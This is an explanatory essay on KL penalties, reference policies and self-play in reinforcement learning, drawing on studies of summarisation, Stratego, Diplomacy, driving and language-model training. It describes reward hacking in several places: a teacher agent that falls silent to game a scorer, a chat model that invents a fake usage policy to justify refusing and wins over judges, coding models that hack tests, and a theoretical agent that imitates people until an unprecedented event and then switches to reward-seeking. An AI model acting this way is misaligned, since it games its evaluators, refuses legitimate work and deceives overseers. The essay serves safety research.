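Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference policy reduced reward hacking in experiments on summarising Reddit posts. If resets only weakened the penalty, they should have made reward hacking worse. The experiments used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, which were used to train a smaller proxy reward model, and it also judged the final policies. The results therefore show how the policies did on the true reward only if the gold model's preferences are treated as the truth.

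The policies began as models fine-tuned on human summaries. The researchers trained them on the proxy, either with a fixed reference policy or with a reset every 200 steps, and tuned beta separately for each method. The table gives the share of posts for which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reset every 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
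| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also compared a run with resets at a beta of 0.3 against a run with a fixed reference at 0.06. The formula predicts the same policy for both after five rounds. Their proxy rewards were fairly similar at about that point, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. The formula can't account for this difference, which must come from how training moves through the network's parameters.

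Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that a flawed reward model often has narrow peaks, where a slight change to an answer greatly changes its score. A policy on such a peak is probably exploiting an error in the reward model. To measure narrowness, they nudged the policy's parameters in 32 random directions and recorded the largest fall in reward. After each reset, the gradient spiked while the reward rose, then shrank once the reward levelled off. At that point the policy settled on a broader peak, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. The next round then started from a region where the reward model was more reliable.

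A further test supports the idea that resets do more than weaken the penalty. The researchers kept the original reference but lowered beta on a schedule, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This worked better than a constant beta but not as well as resets. They suggest that the penalty in each new round helps by keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous round.

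The benefit did not carry over reliably to another task. On general instructions, with a different model as judge, resets and a fixed reference performed about equally for the two smaller models, and resets did worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%). Penalising gradient size directly, without any KL penalty, reached 59.2%. This suggests that the advantage comes from finding broad peaks, and that staying close to a recent policy is one indirect way to find them.

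The theory behind this explanation assumes that actions are continuous and that the true reward changes smoothly, and text doesn't obviously meet these assumptions. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour a broad peak that is wrong. A hack that rewrites a test file might well be such a peak, because it earns full reward whatever else the answer contains.

### Starting from random weights

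The summarisers learned from human examples, and even R1-Zero began as a model of human text, but an agent trained from scratch starts with neither. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes from-scratch experiments with no separate reference model. In these, GRPO's only KL penalty was towards the latest snapshot that had generated data. At a beta of 0.04, this penalty stabilised learning. Without it, the error rose over training when the reward came only at the end of an attempt.

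Resetting the reference policy helps the agent learn, whether or not what it learns is desirable. If the initial policy is uniform, k rounds with resets have the same optimum as an entropy bonus of strength beta/k. Ten rounds at a beta of 1 therefore give the four-move robot at the cliff the same policy as one round at a beta of 0.1. The robot almost never falls if the reward function penalizes falling, and almost always falls if it mistakenly rewards falling. If falling doesn't affect the reward, the robot still falls 25% of the time, however many rounds it trains.

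Slow change could still help developers who inspect each version and are willing to go back to an earlier one. They would need to look for rare events as well as gradual trends. A single update of 0.125 nats, the size in the bell-curve example, can raise the probability of an event from one in a million to about 1.5%. If a harmful strategy becomes common without anyone noticing, the next reset builds it into the reference policy, and the penalty then helps preserve it.

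## What does a self-play reference policy secure?

Resetting the reference policy lets errors in a reward accumulate, but in two-player zero-sum games it can lead to a policy that no opponent can beat on average. In such a game, whatever one player wins, the other loses, as in chess or two-player poker. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy doesn't lose on average against any opponent. A policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent could win against it than against an equilibrium policy.

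### Regularized Nash Dynamics

Two copies of an agent that learn only to beat each other may never settle. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match, and the opponent wins 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. If the matcher leans towards heads, the opponent learns to show tails, so the matcher learns to show tails too, and the policies can circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

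Regularized Nash Dynamics uses a KL penalty to stop the circling. It repeats three steps:

1. Change each player's reward to **reward − beta × ln( new(a) / ref(a) ) + beta × ln( new(b) / ref(b) )**, where a is the player's own action, b is the opponent's, and each ratio uses the policies of the player who acted.
2. Train both players until their policies stop changing.
3. Make the resulting policies the new reference policies.

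Averaged over many games, the middle term is an ordinary KL penalty. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to each player's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023), in *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, explain that the modified game has exactly one fixed point for any reference policy, and that repeatedly resetting the reference policy moves this point towards an equilibrium of the original game.

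Suppose both players start with a reference policy that shows heads 90% of the time, and beta is 1. At each resting point, a player's odds of showing heads are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(advantage of heads/beta), where the advantage depends on what the other player does. Solving for both players at once gives:

| Round | Matcher shows heads | Opponent shows heads |
|---|---|---|
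| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 93% | 61% |
| 2 | 85% | 28% |
| 3 | 63% | 19% |
| 5 | 32% | 42% |
| 10 | 53% | 49% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |

The first round makes the matcher more lopsided, because the opponent still shows heads more often than tails. After that, the two policies spiral inwards. Without resets, they would stay at 93% and 61%. A weaker penalty towards the original reference also helps. At a beta of 0.1, the policies settle at 56% and 45%, though some of the initial lean remains.

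The rules of the game determine where the spiral ends. Any starting reference that gives both sides of the coin some probability leads to the same equilibrium, so its effect on the score eventually disappears.

The starting reference can have a lasting effect on anything the score ignores. Suppose the matcher can show tails or show heads in two ways, one of which cracks the table, and the score ignores the table. Both ways of showing heads earn the same reward, so the formula preserves their relative odds through every reset. If the starting reference chooses uniformly among the three actions, the matcher ends up cracking the table in a quarter of all games. If the starting reference imitated careful people, the matcher would almost never crack it.

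### What self-play has achieved

DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022, learned Stratego using Regularized Nash Dynamics. Stratego is a board wargame in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces and a game often lasts hundreds of moves. Earlier programs had barely reached amateur level. DeepNash played human experts on the Gravon games platform and ranked among its top three players, both for 2022 and for all time. It also learned to bluff without human games to copy.

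Progress since then has been rapid. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report vastly superhuman play for a training cost of a few thousand dollars. In a later version of the paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), they report that the approach also succeeded in cooperative and team games.

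A special scheme for moving the reference may not always be necessary. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe their method in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* as plain policy-gradient self-play with a reward only for winning or losing. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

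Bluffing is a legitimate and necessary part of playing Stratego well. But DeepNash learned to bluff because bluffing helps it win, and self-play would reinforce deception just as readily in a setting where the designers had forgotten to penalise it. A KL penalty towards the resulting policy would help preserve the deception.

### Staying close to a self-play policy

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, studied a KL penalty towards a fixed self-play policy. Their agents first learn a policy for the whole game by self-play. During a game, they train further on the position they face, with the self-play policy as the reference.

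They prove that the reference policy's own exploitability limits the damage when both players retrain on the whole game. Write e for the exploitability of the reference policies and M for the size of the largest payoff. The two players' KL divergences from their reference policies add up to at most e/beta, and the exploitability of the new policies is at most

**e + M × square root of ( 4e / beta )**

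If the reference policies are an exact equilibrium, e is zero and further training changes nothing, however weak the penalty. This guarantee is much better than the one a random reference policy offers, but it weakens quickly when the reference is imperfect. With payoffs of at most 1, a beta of 1 and a reference exploitability of 0.02, the upper bound on exploitability after training is 0.30.

The guarantee also weakens when an agent retrains on a single position, because it has to assume something about the opponent's hidden moves. Suppose the matcher assumes the opponent has shown heads 51% of the time. With a fixed 50–50 reference and a beta of 0.2, retraining moves the matcher only to 55% heads. If the matcher instead resets its reference to its latest policy after each round and keeps the same assumption, it shows heads 98% of the time after 20 rounds. An opponent who always shows tails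 will then win almost every game.

Kubicek and colleagues found that in rock-paper-scissors and a modified matching pennies, the policy stayed near equilibrium with a fixed reference but drifted towards the best response to the assumed opponent when the reference moved. A real opponent could exploit that response.

So resets help when the opponent keeps learning and hurt when the assumed opponent stays the same. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a flawed reward function is more like the unchanging opponent, because it doesn't adapt when a policy exploits it. The convergence proofs for self-play therefore give little reason to expect that resetting the reference will help when training against a fixed proxy reward.

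### Strong policies with holes in them

Large self-play systems only approximate an equilibrium, and even very strong ones can have serious weaknesses. Kubíček and colleagues cite an attack that won 97% of its games against the policy network of a Go program in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system. They also describe a position in a small version of Battleships where only five squares were worth shooting at. A policy trained for three days with Regularized Nash Dynamics chose one of those squares less than 45% of the time.

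In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a similar weakness in DORA, an agent they trained from random weights with no human data. DORA played 26 games of a two-player variant of the board game Diplomacy against leading players, including the top-ranked one. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Yet an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time.

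Beating every available human is therefore weak evidence that a reference policy has low exploitability. A KL penalty towards DORA would help preserve both its skill and the mistakes that the exploiter found.

### When there are many equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria are equally good for a player, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. This stops being true when players need to coordinate. Suppose two allies each choose whether to attack in the north or the south, and each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for both to always attack in the north, and also for both to always attack in the south.

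Here are two separately trained pairs of allies that use a KL penalty with resets and a beta of 1. The reference policy for one pair starts with a slight preference for the north, and the other with a slight preference for the south:

| Round | First pair attacks north | Second pair attacks north |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

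After five rounds, partners from the same pair match 97% of the time. Players from different pairs match only 3% of the time, down from 48% before training. Resets turn the initial lean into a firm convention here, whereas they erased it in matching pennies.

In full Diplomacy, seven players have many opportunities for this kind of mismatch. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. They write orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, but the supporting order has to match the attacking order exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal alliances through their moves.

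DORA also learned this version from scratch, with no KL penalty toward a reference policy. On each turn, it uses one network to propose moves for every player and another to evaluate the resulting positions. It computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed moves, plays according to it, and trains both networks on the result.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against SearchBot, an earlier agent that combines networks trained on human games with a short search. They put one copy of one agent in a game with six copies of another, so equally good agents would average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%:

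| One agent | Six opponents | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when playing alone against six copies of the other, which is what incompatible conventions would produce. If DORA were simply a weak player, SearchBot should have done well against six copies of it. The two DORA runs used the same method with different random seeds and still couldn't work together, which makes incompatible conventions a more convincing explanation.

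Some of DORA's poor showing may be due to weak play in general. In a related experiment, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent from scratch without DORA's procedure for discovering new moves. It scored 3.5% against six SearchBots. Adding the procedure and training for 20% longer raised the score to 8.0%. Better exploration can evidently close part of the gap, even though it doesn't teach an agent human conventions.

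### Starting from human play

One remedy is to start self-play from a policy that imitates people. The 2021 experiments included such an agent, which used a fixed imitation policy to propose moves during training. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, far above DORA, but its score fell to 34.3% after 100,000 updates and 28.4% after 300,000. An agent that updated its proposals during training scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates.

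Further self-play made an initially human-like agent worse with human-like partners, and Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results by stopping early. Stopping early has an effect similar to that of a KL penalty, but the developer has to guess when to stop.

An actual penalty came from piKL, a planning method that Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each player in piKL tries to maximise expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from a policy that imitates people. The planner simulates many rounds of play on the current turn. In each round, it sets the probability of a move a in proportion to

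**exp( ( Q(a) + beta × ln ref(a) ) / ( k + beta ) )**

Q(a) is the move's average reward against the other players' moves in earlier rounds, and k is a temperature that shrinks over the rounds. As k approaches zero, the expression approaches ref(a) × exp(Q(a)/beta). This is the same reweighting as in the formula for the best penalised policy, except that the reward now depends on players who are adjusting their moves at the same time.

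Suppose people would support an ally 20% of the time in some position and attack alone 80% of the time, and supporting the ally has an expected score 0.02 higher. At a beta of 0.1, the planner supports the ally 23% of the time. At 0.01 it does so 65% of the time, and at 0.0001 almost always.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues extended piKL by drawing beta at random for each player in each round. A high beta represents a player who behaves much like the human average, and a low beta one who plays more strategically. They used this planner during self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus, with a human imitation policy as the fixed reference.

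### Did the penalty make the difference?

The 2022 experiments compared agents with and without a human start and a human reference. Each played in a mixed population of other agents, and the standard error of each score is about one percentage point:

| Agent | Starting networks | Penalty in self-play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Random | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Human imitation | None | 15% |
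| Diplodocus-High | Human imitation | Beta of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human imitation | Beta of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% |

Human initialization alone gave DNVI only a slight advantage over DORA, and DNVI's moves became less like human play as training went on. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how often an agent's most likely move matched the one a person chose in held-out games. DORA and DNVI matched far less often than Diplodocus-High, whose accuracy stayed high while its score improved.

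This is good evidence that the penalty itself helped. DNVI and Diplodocus began with the same kind of human knowledge, but DNVI, which had no penalty, lost much of it. The benefit therefore can't come entirely from starting with a human-like policy.

The penalty preserved human convention because the reference policy contained it. The piKL formula itself does not favour human moves over DORA's. If the reference policy had been a copy of DORA, the same term would have favoured DORA's conventions, and a new agent would probably have learned to cooperate well with DORA and badly with people. If the reference had come from a different DORA run, the agent might not have cooperated well even with the first DORA. These are extrapolations, since none of the Diplomacy runs used a KL penalty towards a self-play policy.

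#### Results against people

Bakhtin and colleagues also organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Rank by Elo rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1st | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3rd | 26% |
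| BRBot | 6th | 23% |
| DORA | 32nd | 13% |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, both people and agents, who played at least five games. Elo ratings estimate skill while allowing for the strength of the opposition. Three Diplomacy experts then reviewed anonymised games, and all three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One said that DORA tended to misjudge what people would do and didn't account for their vindictiveness.

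BRBot was trained similarly to Diplodocus, but without a KL penalty and against opponents that followed the human imitation policy. It learned to do well against people without any pressure to play like them. Its score of 23% against people is not clearly below Diplodocus's 26% and 27%, because the standard errors are about four percentage points. The gap was wider in the experiments among agents, where BRBot scored 18% and Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

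Diplodocus's own moves were also under very little pressure to be human-like. When planning a turn, it modelled players as having a range of betas, but it chose its own move with a beta of 0.0001, except on the first turn. At that strength, a gain of 0.002 in expected score offsets 20 nats of divergence. The penalty mainly affected Diplodocus's predictions of other players' moves and its valuations of positions. It also affected the agent's own moves indirectly, because the candidate moves came from a network trained on penalised self-play.

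So the benefit in Diplomacy came largely from predicting people well, which is different from confining the agent to what people do. A penalty used this way can make an agent a better partner while leaving it free to take an unusual action that scores slightly better.

#### Other differences between the agents

DNVI differs from Diplodocus in more than the penalty, since it computed its equilibria with a different algorithm, regret matching. Two tests make the algorithm a less likely explanation for the gap. When Bakhtin and colleagues gave agents the same search settings at evaluation, Diplodocus-High still did far better than DNVI. And networks that had only imitated people scored no higher in the mixed population with the new planner than with an ordinary one, so most of the gain depended on using the penalty during self-play.

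The choice of test population is harder to dismiss. The population consisted of eight agents built to be broadly human-like, five of which used the same family of planner as Diplodocus. An agent that models its opponents as planning with a human reference policy has an advantage when most of them do.

The human tournament avoids this problem but didn't include DNVI, so it can't show how an agent with a human start and no penalty would have done against people. DORA took part and has no penalty, but it also differs from Diplodocus in its starting networks, search algorithm and method of exploring new moves.

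### Human-like driving from self-play

Driving also combines a personal goal with a need to coordinate. A simulated car rewarded only for reaching its destination without a crash might follow an alien convention, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, as long as all the other cars are copies that do the same.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how much human driving data a reference policy needs. They trained policies from random weights on the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Some agents also received a KL penalty for diverging from a fixed policy, which had been trained to imitate between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving.

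They then placed one trained agent among recorded human traffic in 10,000 new scenarios of about nine seconds each:

| Human driving used for the reference | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

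(The last column counts every collision, including those that were not the agent's fault.)

Penalizing divergence from a reference policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The overall success rate hardly changed, because the agents left the road more often, and with the 10-minute reference it fell. The drop in severe collisions is stronger evidence for the penalty. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

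The penalised agents also drove more like people. They left larger gaps, gave way at junctions and took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for agents without the penalty. The designers had not included any of these behaviours in the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages haste because it discounts later rewards, whereas human drivers rarely try to arrive as early as physically possible.

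The penalty also reduced collisions when all the cars in a scenario used the same policy, from 1.0% to 0.2% with a 30-minute reference. A shared human convention may therefore help machines coordinate with each other, although the experiment can't show whether some other sensible convention would have worked equally well.

The policies also drove considerably better than the references they were tied to. Self-play seems to have corrected many of the imitation policy's mistakes while keeping its style. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how this happens or how much it depends on the quality of the reference policy.

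The penalty on these agents uses KL(reference, new), the reverse of the usual direction, so it penalizes an agent heavily for dropping human habits but only lightly for adding new ones. Suppose the reference never swerves in some situation, and a new policy swerves 10% of the time and otherwise copies the reference. The divergence is only 0.1 nats in this direction but infinite in the usual one. The earlier bounds on rare events therefore don't apply to these agents, and preventing unusual dangerous actions depends more on the sparse reward. *SPACeR* (2025), a related method for self-play driving, uses the usual direction, with a pretrained model of human driving as the reference.

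Recorded traffic is an imperfect substitute for human drivers, because the other cars follow their logged paths whatever the agent does, and some will hit it from behind. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, the penalised agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Nobody tested these policies on real roads.

Self-play can produce naturalistic driving without human data. Cornelisse and colleagues point to GIGAFLOW, an earlier system that did this with nine individually tuned reward terms and randomised training conditions, so people still supplied the driving conventions, but through the reward rather than through data.

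The driving experiments have the same limitation as the Diplomacy ones, since Cornelisse and colleagues did not test a penalty towards another self-play driver. Their unpenalised agents would be an obvious reference policy to try. Those agents reached their goals in nearly every scenario, but they drove very fast, swerved around other vehicles and threaded through narrow gaps. A strong penalty towards one of them would presumably favour all these habits.

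## Is a reference policy that imitates humans enough?

A policy trained to imitate people only estimates what they do, so an agent can stay close to the policy without behaving as people would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gap makes the KL penalty unreliable for advanced agents, and the 2025 conference version keeps the argument. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what its demonstrators would do, so it has to assign some probability to acts they would never perform, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple ones. An agent that seeks reward can then adopt such an act while increasing the KL divergence only slightly.

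The argument requires only that the demonstrators would avoid the outcomes the penalty is meant to prevent, not that they are good in every way.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Imitation training makes KL(people, imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent, imitator) small. Safety depends on KL(agent, people), which can still be large because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do obey it, so two towns that are each within 10 km of a third are within 20 km of each other.

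Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to prove that an agent can have zero KL divergence from a good imitator of a person but infinite divergence from the person. Suppose the person always shows tails and the imitator shows heads 1% of the time. KL(person, imitator) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(agent, person) is infinite because the agent sometimes shows heads and the person never does.

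The gap can also be large when no action is impossible. Suppose people would take a shortcut once in a billion attempts, and the imitator would take it once in a thousand. Imitation training does little to correct this error, which adds only 0.001 nats to KL(people, imitator). An agent that always takes the shortcut is 6.9 nats from the imitator and 20.7 nats from the people. At a beta of 0.05, the penalty measured from the imitator is 0.35 units of reward, but it would be 1.04 units if developers could measure it from the people. If the shortcut earns one extra unit of reward, only the penalty measured from the people would outweigh the gain.

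More data closes the gap slowly. Suppose an imitator starts by treating all possible rates of shortcut-taking as equally likely, then sees people work honestly n times in a row. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should assign a probability of 1/(n + 2) to a shortcut next time. Taking the shortcut once then adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence after a thousand examples, and only twice as much, 13.8 nats, after a million. In a kind of situation the imitator has never seen, n is zero and the shortcut adds just 0.69 nats.

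### The program that waits

Real imitators generalise, so they can usually apply what they learned in one situation to another. To account for this, Cohen and colleagues study Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length. The method then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

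Suppose such an imitator has observed people up to the end of 2029. One program predicts that people will keep behaving as they have. A second makes the same predictions until 2030, then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. The second is an absurd account of people, but it fits the observations exactly as well as the first, and only its extra length counts against it.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem turns this into a bound. It applies to any event that has not happened before, and the proof has four steps:

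1. Take any program that predicts human actions. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target and follows it.
2. The variant needs extra code to recognise the event, calculate the reward, specify the target and run the search. If this takes Δ bits, the variant starts with at least 2^-Δ times the weight of the original program.
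3. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a variant. When the event happens, the variants together hold at least 2^-Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^-Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The logarithm of the two policies' probability ratio is therefore never more than Δ × ln 2, and neither is its average:

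**KL(reward-seeker, imitator) ≤ Δ × ln 2 nats**

(The 2024 version prints the bound with a division by log 2. With natural logarithms that gives a figure about twice as large, which is still true but looser than the proof allows. In bits, the bound is simply Δ.)

This bound has no term for the amount of training data, the good character of the demonstrators, or how long the agent acts. The agent can copy the imitator with no KL penalty until the event occurs, then switch to seeking reward and incur a penalty once, for the switch.

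### How expensive is the switch?

Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of the code small, since it only has to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements, but they don't estimate its length. The target is harder to assess because the program needs a number that determines when the search stops, and that number depends on the probability the imitator assigned to the whole history so far. The program's designer can adjust the target to make the number simpler, though this may lose some reward.

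Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, a very short program by everyday standards. The switch then adds at most 693 nats to the KL divergence. At a beta of 0.05, the penalty could reach about 35 units of reward, so an agent with one unit to gain might well not make the switch. At the beta of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the penalty is at most 0.69 units, so the same agent would still gain by making the switch.

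How long the agent runs also matters. An agent that earns a unit of reward every day for ten years has more than 3,000 units at stake, while the penalty for switching stays the same. A budget of 0.01 nats per token reaches 693 nats after about 70,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore a serious reason to worry about weak penalties and long-running agents, but little reason to doubt a strong penalty on a single short answer.

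Training on more data helps only by increasing the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "the agent has reached step one trillion" is easy to describe but can't have happened before step one trillion. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

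Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. If it is capped at 5 percentage points, an agent can move 5 percentage points of probability to a disastrous plan, however unlikely that plan was under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the reference policy perfectly imitates trusted people. A finite KL divergence prevents the agent from doing anything to which the reference policy gives zero probability, which would be valuable if the reference policy gave zero probability to the acts we want to prevent.

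### A teacher that learns to say nothing

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a language model. They used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model they described in 2024 as nearly state of the art. It served as the reference policy for an agent playing a teacher, and it also played the student. A smaller model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation.

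The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that also stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the agents in the other runs.

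The agents learned to leave the teacher's turns blank. The student tended to reply with a blank as well, which the scoring model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Blank turns are very short, so many more of them fit into a conversation. The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to change the spacing or make every reply blank, but they used nearly all of it on the same strategy and had moderate success.

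Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several blank turns in a row, Mixtral itself expected more of them, so staying silent added almost nothing. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | Transcript judged better | Transcript judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
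| 10-nat agent and base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, blank turns stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

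#### The argument from 22,000 conversations

The budget limited how far the agent moved from Mixtral, but the theory is about how far it moved from people. Nobody can measure the distance from people directly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. If an agent always does something that happens in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations (exp(10) is about 22,000), then it is more than 10 nats from real conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from the data than from the model trained on it, as in the coin example.

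The guess is reasonable for classrooms, but Mixtral learned from text. Web pages might include broken transcripts in which one speaker's lines are missing, and it is sensible to predict more blanks in such a document. Cohen and colleagues didn't count such cases. Some of the agent's silence may therefore be accurate imitation of odd documents, which would still be bad for the student but wouldn't show an error in the imitator.

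The arithmetic is also weaker for the 10-nat agents than it looks, because they didn't always fall silent. An agent that fell silent in half its conversations would be more than 10 nats from real data only if real teachers fell silent in fewer than about one in two billion. The 20-nat agents fell silent more reliably, but they would be more than 20 nats from real data only if real teachers did so less than once in exp(20), or about 485 million, conversations.

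#### What the experiment left out

The experiment did not test an important step in the theory. The theorem requires reward-seeking behaviour to have a short description, so that the imitator can't assign it a negligible probability. Silence has a short description, but for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, since a reward-seeker pushed a good language model into a simple pattern with little KL divergence and kept it there.

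A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compares KL-penalised RL to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In both cases, an optimiser maximises a flawed score while staying close to the original image or the reference policy. The commenter proposes applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would also have to look normal. A summary such as "the teacher never answered" would probably look odd even if each blank line did not. The idea is untested, and it needs a reference policy that can distinguish normal summaries from odd ones.

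How far the theorem applies to neural networks depends on whether they favor short programs, as Solomonoff induction does. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that they roughly do, and later theoretical work also suggests this. But we can't infer from a rough preference for simplicity how many nats a particular plan would add to the KL divergence from a particular network. A stronger imitator should know more about what people wouldn't do, but a stronger agent should also be better at finding whatever the imitator has failed to rule out.

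### Evidence from newer language models

Experiments suggest that a KL penalty towards a language model often fails to stop reward hacking when it is weak enough to allow useful learning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models against small judge models and scored them with a larger one. They tried KL penalties from 0 to 0.1 against a weak judge and saw similar reward hacking at every strength, so they left the penalty out of their main runs.

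In one of those main runs, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare its refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing benchmark, judges preferred its answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The run doesn't test a penalty, but the trick is a simple template that works on almost any request, which is the sort of behaviour Cohen and colleagues expect a reward-seeker to find.

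A strong enough KL penalty can suppress hacking, but it can also keep the model from learning. In coding experiments reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty hacked in 49.8% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training. A stronger KL penalty reduced the hacking, but accuracy then stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's under every prompt tested, because the penalty had mostly stopped the model from learning. Li and colleagues conclude from their multiplication experiment that a KL penalty helps only when the base model's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the mix training would reach.

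The context can also reduce the KL penalty on a hack, because a reference policy will usually give a hack a higher probability when the prompt describes how to do it. The prompts that Golechha and colleagues used described the hacks, so the penalty on hacking was probably smaller from the start.

Other methods sometimes do better than a KL penalty. Besides the summarisation results, Ackermann and colleagues report that penalising the size of the gradient outperformed a KL penalty on two mathematics tasks. The gradient penalty kept one model from focusing on the format of its answers when a simple rule gave the reward, and kept another from hacking a judge model. It needs no reference policy, so it doesn't depend on how well such a policy imitates humans.

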